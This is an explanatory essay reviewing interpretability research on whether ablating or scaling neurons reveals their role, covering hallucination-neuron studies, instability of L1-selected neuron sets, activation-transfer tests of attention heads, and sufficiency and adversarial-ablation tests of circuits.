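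Shapley values, from game theory, summarise the effects of many subsets in one number per neuron. The researcher ablates the whole set, then restores the neurons one at a time in a random order and records how much the margin rises with each. A neuron's Shapley value is the average rise when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the effect of the whole set, and a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to the units of neural networks.

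For the OR gate with a margin of 3, whichever neuron returns first restores the whole margin and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Single ablation would give both a zero. But the neurons in the AND and ADDER gates also get 1.5 each. Shapley values can show that redundant neurons have a role, but the researcher needs the results for the separate subsets to learn whether either neuron is enough, both are required, or each contributes separately.

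If a model spreads the same information over very many neurons, researchers can also remove the information rather than the neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with specially designed units, where ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing a direction from the residual stream, which blocks the contributions of all units along that direction at once. This can show that the model uses the information, but not which neurons supply it.

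## Why do studies of hallucination neurons disagree?

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons can predict its hallucinations, and that scaling those neurons' activations changes how readily the model goes along with false claims. Later studies confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations. But in one of these studies silencing the neurons hardly changed how often models were wrong, and in another it made their answers slightly worse.

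### From prediction to intervention

Gao and colleagues asked six models trivia questions ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely, leaving out those where it admitted not knowing. They then measured each neuron's share of its MLP block's output, a quantity called CETT:

CETTⱼ = length of aⱼwⱼ / length of the block's whole output

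In the toy model from the first section, neuron 1 adds a vector of length 3.35 and the whole output has length 2.06, so neuron 1's CETT is 1.63. CETT can exceed 1 because the neurons' contributions partly cancel. It measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction.

Next, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise false answers from each neuron's CETT, averaged over the tokens that state the answer. The classifier gives each neuron a weight θⱼ, and an L1 penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, leaves most weights at exactly zero after training. The neurons with positive weights, whose CETT tends to be larger when the answer is false, are the "H-neurons". Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

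On new trivia questions, the classifier for Gemma 3 4B was right 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.0 percent for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. The advantage mostly held for other kinds of questions. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the H-neurons did worse than random ones (43.1 percent compared with 50.6 percent).

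To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and obeyed harmful instructions. This "compliance" generally rose with the factor, by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. But they don't report scaling random neurons for comparison, although they did use a random-neuron control for detection, so scaling any 35 neurons might have had a similar effect.

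Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, describes a replication on Gemma 3 4B that supplies the missing control. Nguyen scaled 38 selected neurons and eight random sets of 38, then gave the model 1,000 questions with misleading context. According to Nguyen's progress report *Week 2*, the model followed the context this often:

| Factor | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 64.2% | about 66.0% |
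| 1 (intact) | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% | about 66.1% |

The selected neurons also had a larger effect than three random sets on questions with false premises. This is good evidence that the effect on compliance is real in this model and doesn't come from disturbing just any neurons. But the effect is small. In Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, scaling the neurons didn't change whether the model followed the context in 862 of 1,000 answers. It followed the context at every scaling factor in 600 cases and at none in 262. Nguyen didn't test whether scaling the neurons also damaged the model's general abilities.

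### When the outcome is a wrong answer

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately for six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. They scaled the neurons' activations in three models and tested each model on 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the activations raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 percentage points. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

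Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers also transferred poorly between domains. Their average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different ones. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

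The domains also differ in format. Only general knowledge had open-ended questions; in the others, the model chose from a list or a pair of labels. Some of the best transfer was between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to structured reasoning, but these were also the two domains with multiple-choice questions of four or five options. And misjudging the sentiment of a financial headline hardly counts as a hallucination, so some of these classifiers may have learned to recognise other kinds of error.

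Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that classifiers transferred better between three sets of open-ended questions. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on trivia. A change of subject alone is therefore less likely to explain the poor transfer in the other study.

Cavus and colleagues also scaled the neurons they had selected, and measured the share of right answers on 500 questions:

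| | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons zeroed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Silencing the "hallucination neurons" made the answers slightly worse, and so did amplifying them. Cavus and colleagues say the effect of silencing was statistically significant and larger than that of random neurons. But their p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) come from comparing the silenced model with the intact one, not with the random control. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons and 1.4 with random ones, a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the drop from silencing the selected ones, so these small differences could easily be noise.

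### Why a sparse classifier picks arbitrary neurons

Cavus and colleagues argue that even if the selected neurons have an effect, they aren't the only location of the hallucination signal. They propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour depends on a few neurons chosen by a sparse classifier. The overlap between two sets of neurons is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

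| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Does each selected neuron correlate strongly with one outside the set? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 in size | 19 of 22 do |
| Does the same set come out when the training examples are resampled? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does an L2 penalty, which favours many small weights, rank the same neurons highest? | Less than half of them | 0 to 25% |
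| Does changing the set do more than changing random neurons in the same layers? | No larger effect | 0.472 against 0.482 |
| Do other datasets and models yield the same neurons? | Overlap near zero | No neuron common to all three datasets |

The figure of 22 neurons is the sum of the counts for the three datasets (ten, eight and four). Trivia and biomedical questions have four neurons in common, whereas chance alone would almost never produce even one shared neuron among 348,160.

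Close correlates are a problem because of how the L1 penalty works. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same CETT, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 2. Then all of these weights give the same predictions:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so details such as the order in which the program updates the weights can determine which neuron enters the set. The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight.

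Real neurons are rarely identical, but L1 can keep one and discard the other because of a small difference between them. Linear regression shows this more simply than the classifier does. In this example, all variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and training minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Neuron A has a correlation of 0.50 with the label ("false answer"), neuron B has a correlation of 0.48 with it, and the two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

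1. If only A is in use, its best weight is its correlation with the label minus the penalty: 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.
2. A now accounts for most of what B could predict. What remains for B is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195.
3. A small weight on B would reduce the error at a rate of 0.195 but add to the penalty at a rate of 0.2. B's weight therefore stays at zero.
4. In another sample of questions, chance might give B the correlation of 0.50 and A that of 0.48. Then B would get the weight of 0.30 and A would get none.

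With an L2 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, neuron A would get a weight of 0.27 and neuron B 0.19 in the first sample, and the reverse in the second. Both neurons would have nonzero weights in both samples, and those weights would change only modestly between samples.

The 19 neurons probably have close correlates because many neurons respond to the same features of a text. CETT may also contribute, because it divides the value of every neuron in a layer by the length of the same output vector, so the values tend to rise together when that vector is short. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have such close correlates, so 19 of 22 may not be unusual. Even so, the classifier could have selected near-substitutes for those 19 neurons.

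Nguyen's replication shows this instability. In the set of 38, one neuron in layer 20 had a weight 1.65 times as large as the next. *Neuron 4288*, Nguyen's page about it, reports that the neuron dropped out of the set under a stronger penalty and fell to fifth and then eleventh place under weaker ones. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. Loosening the penalty also enlarged the set from 38 neurons to 219 and raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.5 to 80.5 percent, so the number of "hallucination neurons" depends partly on the penalty chosen for the classifier.

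Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467. They take this as evidence of a genuine signal, but it is too low for a stable set by the standard of Cavus and colleagues. Both can be right, because two sets of ten neurons with that overlap share about six. That is far more than chance would produce, but an experimenter who zeroed one set would leave about four neurons of the other untouched.

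### Predicting an error without causing it

Neurons can predict a false answer without influencing it. For example, if a question mentions an unfamiliar name, some neurons may respond to the name while the model makes up an answer because it lacks the knowledge. CETT doesn't show that a neuron influences the answer, because a neuron can add a long vector that has little effect on which answer the model gives.

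A neuron can also predict errors by tracking some other property of the response. When Nguyen averaged CETT over whole responses, 36 of the 38 neurons tracked response length more strongly than truth. This weakens the case for calling these neurons detectors of falsehood, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with misleading context, where Nguyen scored only the letter the model chose.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared prediction and control directly, using medical questions and four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.863, and a classifier using 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. Careful selection helped mainly when the classifier was limited to fewer than about 50 neurons. Gao and colleagues' detection control therefore doesn't show that the signal is confined to a few neurons,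 because a few hundred random neurons may predict hallucinations nearly as well as selected ones, even though a few dozen predict them poorly.

Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the activations of the selected neurons. Across the four models and four datasets, this shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference of 0.0042 had a 95 percent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and stronger interventions didn't reliably change the correctness of the answers. Some datasets contained too few hallucinations for a sensitive test, and each intervention covered only one layer. Still, as in Vaddi and Vaddi's study, neurons that predicted wrong answers well had little influence on them.

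### Which differences explain the disagreement?

The interventions differ in several ways at once:

| | Models | Neurons selected | Outcome | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, including the next three | Positive weights | Compliance | Generally lower compliance |
| Nguyen | Gemma 3 4B | Positive weights | Compliance | 1.8 points lower |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B | Non-zero weights | Wrong answers | 0.2 points higher |
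| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Non-zero weights | Right answers | 0.9 to 2.4 points lower |

The choice of models can't be the main reason the studies disagree, because each later study used at least one model that Gao and colleagues had also tested.

The number of neurons may explain part of the disagreement. Cavus and colleagues zeroed nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while Nguyen scaled 38. But Gao and colleagues report rising compliance for Llama-3.1-8B too, where their set had only about nine neurons, so a small set doesn't guarantee a null result.

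The choice between zeroing the neurons and amplifying them also matters little. In Nguyen's study, tripling had a larger effect than zeroing (4.5 points against 1.8), but a factor of 3 is also twice as far from 1 as a factor of 0 is. Per unit of change in the factor, the effects were 2.25 and 1.8 points. Vaddi and Vaddi found no effect from either zeroing or tripling.

Labelling and selection are harder to rule out as reasons for the disagreement. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers when they labelled the training examples, so their classifier may have picked some neurons that predict "I don't know" rather than a false claim. They also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. A negative weight marks a neuron that contributes more when the answer is right, so zeroing that neuron could lower accuracy. If a set contains neurons with positive and negative weights, the effects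 of zeroing them could cancel, which might partly explain the null result of Vaddi and Vaddi.

Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their L1 penalty partly to preserve the model's trivia score when the selected neurons were suppressed. This favours neurons that can be silenced without lowering accuracy. Suppressing their set could therefore affect compliance and still leave accuracy almost unchanged.

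The evidence best supports the explanation that the studies measure different outcomes. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 falsely. Silencing some neurons makes it less likely to answer, so it declines two questions it would have got right and four it would have got wrong. Accuracy falls from 50 to 48 percent, and the number of false answers falls from 50 to 46. The model has become worse by the scoring of Cavus and colleagues, who count refusals as wrong, but better by a count of hallucinations. If the questions require a choice between given options, as in five of the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi tested, the model has little opportunity to decline and its score may not change.

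A single set of neurons could therefore produce all three results. Findings for Gemma 3 4B support this: Nguyen found an effect on compliance, while Cavus and colleagues found little effect on accuracy beyond that of random neurons. But the two experiments used different sets, and neither study reports right answers, false answers and refusals separately. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* gives another reason to report outcomes separately. Ablating 200 selected sparse autoencoder features had a much larger effect than ablating random ones, but as the title indicates, it induced hallucinations and did not improve the model's calibration.

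### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, a researcher could build two sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, one by the method of Gao and colleagues and one by that of Cavus and colleagues. The next step would be to scale each set by 0, 2 and 3, do the same with many matched random sets, and give every version of the model the same questions. Each question would appear in an open-ended form, where the researcher counts right answers, false answers and refusals separately, and in a multiple-choice form. A third version would add misleading context. The explanations predict different results:

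| Source of the disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The outcome measured | One set changes compliance and refusals but hardly affects multiple-choice answers |
| Labelling and selection | The two sets have different effects on the same outcome |
| Zeroing or amplifying | Factors of 2 and 3 have an effect, but 0 does not |
| Substitutes outside the set | Zeroing a set together with its close correlates does much more than zeroing the set alone, and more than zeroing equally many random neurons |

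The last test is needed because neurons with similar CETT values can have different output vectors, so a neuron that could replace another in the classifier may not be able to do so in the model.

The experiment would also need far more questions than Cavus and colleagues used. If an intervention changes 5 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the net change measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the effect in dispute. With 8,000 questions, the standard error would be a quarter of a point.

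## Does showing that neurons are necessary show what they do?

Suppose a set of neurons passes every test so far. Zeroing it stops the behaviour, zeroing random sets does much less damage, and performance on control prompts doesn't drop. The model needs these neurons, but the tests don't show what they contribute. If the 18 Lion King neurons passed these tests, they might represent Scar himself. They might also keep the model answering with a character's name, scale a signal that other neurons produce, or supply a near-constant value that later layers rely on. Zeroing them could spoil the answer in all four cases.

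Copying in the neurons' activations from another riddle would help to tell these roles apart:

| What the neurons do | Expected effect of activations from a riddle with another answer |
|---|---|
| Represent the answer | The model moves towards the other riddle's answer |
| Keep the format | Little change, if both riddles call for a name |
| Scale a signal | The right answer's lead grows or shrinks, but the other riddle's answer gains no special advantage |
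| Supply a constant | Almost no change |

### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this idea to attention heads. The study separates four kinds of evidence about a head's role:

- Necessity: zeroing the head at every token lowers the log-probability of the right answer.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation what kind of task the prompt sets. Quirke's classifier averages the activations for each task and assigns a new prompt to the nearest average.
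- Repair: after zeroing the head, the experimenter puts back its normal activation from the same prompt, and the damage shrinks.
- Transfer: the experimenter copies the head's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation, and the model performs the source's operation.

Repair has a simple measure:

recovery = (damage with the head zeroed − damage after restoring it) / damage with the head zeroed

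Quirke restored activations either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, to find out when the model needs the head.

The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and five kinds of calculation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Factual questions were an extra control. For each model and kind of prompt, Quirke selected five heads whose removal hurt that kind more than any other. The damage was clearly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations.

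Decodability was weak evidence. The classifier identified the kind of prompt 76 to 93 percent of the time from the selected heads, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well. Vankadaru and colleagues similarly found that 500 random neurons predicted hallucinations almost as well as selected ones.

### Adding and subtracting hours

The five attention heads selected for clock-time questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked especially promising. The questions asked what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time. Zeroing the heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats.

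The leading head was in the first layer. Restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6 percent. The model therefore needs this head mainly when processing the prompt, which is consistent with the head helping to select the operation.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from addition prompts into matching subtraction prompts. For example, the subtraction prompt might ask for the time two hours before 5:00, and the addition prompt for the time two hours after. If the head carries the instruction to add, the copied activation should make the model favour 7:00 over 3:00. In the experiment, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which looks like a success.

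But it rose by 1.338 nats when the source and target prompts used the same operation but differed in other ways. With no new operation to transfer, the rise must have come from something else in the source prompt. Other candidate answers gained too, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the head's activation carries broad information about its prompt and doesn't work as a switch for addition.

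For eight heads or sets of heads, including this one, restoring activations at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 82 percent of the damage. None of the eight cleanly transferred an operation. Restoring one Mistral head for dates repaired all the damage, but replacing its activation with one from another prompt changed the log-probability of that other prompt's answer by only 0.001 nats.

Labeling a head by what it is necessary for can be misleading. Another head, in Qwen, accounted for most of the selective damage to arithmetic, but it would be wrong to call it an arithmetic head. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired only 2 percent, so it probably supports an answer that the model has already worked out. When the model wrote its own answers, zeroing this head spoiled 9.2 percent of the arithmetic answers and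 up to 10 percent of the answers on a control task.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. The target prompt explicitly specifies subtraction, and the heads Quirke did not change still carry information from that prompt. A single head might represent addition and still be too weak to override the other heads.

Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, adding a "function vector", a direction averaged from worked examples of a task, raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 percent on prompts that didn't specify the task. The vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention raised the rate of successful overrides from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. But only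 one of three training runs produced a compact state that could be moved. The method can therefore detect some kinds of state, though not necessarily the kind that a head in a large model would carry.

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation, with 25 prompts per kind of calculation. Many of the transfer results have no confidence intervals. The main tests cover attention heads, so MLP neurons might behave differently. Quirke therefore claims only that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, and leaves open whether other parts of these models hold a transferable state.

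### From Dallas to Austin

There is stronger positive evidence of what some MLP neurons do. Arora and colleagues predicted how a model's answer should change if a group of neurons had a particular role, then tested the prediction.

They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 neurons that contributed substantially to its leading predictions. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which another model had generated, and sorted them into six groups:

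| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. The model no longer identified the right state, but it still matched a state to its capital. A general impairment would be unlikely to cause such a specific mistake.

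The labels are less precise than the table suggests. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "Say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". All six groups were tested together on only one question, and a factor of −4 can push activations far outside their usual range. Scaling random neurons by the same factors would be a useful comparison. There is broader evidence for one of the "say a capital" neurons, the late neuron mentioned in the first section, because it was tested on 50 questions.

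In the work on subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and their apparent roles depended on where in the sentence they acted. One example is "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, they were in very late layers and responded to the form of the verb. This suggests that the model first represents whether the subject is singular or plural and later uses that to choose the verb form. Ablating either group could cause the same error, so the error alone wouldn't reveal which step the group performs. But these descriptions of the neurons are based on the texts that activate each one most, which is closer to showing what can be decoded from a neuron than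 to testing what it does.

Arora and colleagues also left 12 neurons out of their circuits by hand. These neurons were active in every dataset and at many token positions, so they didn't seem to carry information about any particular task. Zeroing them might still do serious damage, and a search based only on damage could wrongly include them as part of the reasoning.

### Keeping the set and ablating the rest

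In a sufficiency test, such as Arora and colleagues' faithfulness score for verbs, the experimenter ablates everything under study except the target set.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits were both sufficient and necessary for a task. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 nats (a typical probability of 0.86 for the right token) when all activations outside it were fixed at their means. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary.

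One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two neurons in the first MLP block. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. The task presumably fails if either neuron is removed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could tell their roles apart because they followed the connections, which an ablation score doesn't describe.

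Their account of another circuit predicted a mistake they hadn't yet seen. To close nested lists with the right number of brackets, the model appeared to estimate nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal. The intact model did fail on longer lists, and so did similarly capable models with ordinary dense weights. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, partly because the test didn't involve ablating anything.

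### Errors that cancel

One weakness of sufficiency tests is that errors can cancel when an experimenter ablates many units together. For example, if a kept set contributes 2 to the right answer's margin, unit A outside it contributes 4, and unit B contributes −4, then removing the contributions of both A and B leaves the margin unchanged at 2.

| Units ablated outside the set | Margin |
|---|---|
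| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| Only A | −2 |
| Only B | 6 |

The usual test covers only the second row, which makes the kept set look sufficient. The third row shows that the answer also depends on A when B is active. A large model contains many such combinations, and a search for a small circuit may return one whose errors happen to cancel.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter requirement, that the behaviour should survive ablating any combination of the supposedly unimportant units. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so they sample some at random and use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones. They call this search adversarial ablation.

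They worked with a small language model of 67 million parameters. Their units weren't neurons but "subcomponents", simple pieces of the model's weight matrices that each read one direction and write another. Given "The princess lost", the intact model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. They looked for subcomponents that could support this prediction in two ways:

| | Kept set found by ablating all the rest | Kept set found with random and adversarial ablation |
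|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| "her" with all the rest ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| "her" under random ablations | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| "her" under adversarial ablations | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents passed both the ordinary test and the test with random ablations. In the ordinary test, the model became more confident than when it was intact. Yet some combination of ablations outside the set almost eliminated the right answer, "her". Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can promote "her" but can't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Using random ablation during the search produced a set of 14 subcomponents, which also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

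In a second example, the two kinds of test contradicted each other. The model had to close an angle bracket, and did so with a probability of 0.547. Ablating a few attention subcomponents in the intact model lowered this to 0.015, so the model needed them. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same subcomponents from a kept set of 158 and ablated everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. Under the ordinary sufficiency test, they would have counted as unimportant. The researchers write in their summary of the work, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that such results cast some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods.

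### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on weight-sparse models with short stories instead of code and found related problems. One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that got it right more than 95 percent of the time, while a circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Pruning had in effect created a new behaviour through the choice of what to remove, so a sufficient circuit isn't necessarily one that the intact model uses.

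Other circuits solved a real task using the wrong rule. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked equally well. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the intact model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Testing a circuit on prompts where two rules give different answers can therefore expose a mistake that more prompts of the original kind would miss.

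Part of the problem may be the final layer normalisation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation then enlarges what remains, so a few units can have an effect that normally takes many. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its values from the intact model, the circuits became much larger, but they generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this isn't a complete remedy. Drori also used zero ablation, and suspects that mean ablation, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used, would have given more faithful circuits.

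Arora and colleagues' circuits could have the same weakness, since their sufficiency test also ablates everything outside the set at once. A commenter on Drori's post suspects that errors cancel in recent studies of neurons too, but hadn't checked. This may be less of a problem here because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contributions and didn't search directly for the set that gave the best result after pruning. They also ablated the circuit alone, which damaged agreement as expected, and the steering experiments changed a few neurons while the rest of the model kept running.

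Adversarial ablation could test these circuits more directly, but it can also be too strict. For example, a circuit might leave out 1,000 neurons, half of which add 0.1 to the right answer's margin and half of which subtract 0.1. If the margin is 5, ablating all 1,000 leaves it at 5, and ablating a random half typically changes it by about 1.6. An adversary would ablate only the 500 helpful neurons, which lowers the margin to −45. Those small contributions could be noise, in which case the test would reject a good explanation.

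One way to limit this is to make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each text separately. Bushnaq and colleagues did this when they evaluated their full set of subcomponents, but the result still depended heavily on how long the adversary searched. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 40.2 nats after 320. They don't settle how much robustness to require, but suggest that an explanation should at least survive the ablations researchers are likely to perform.
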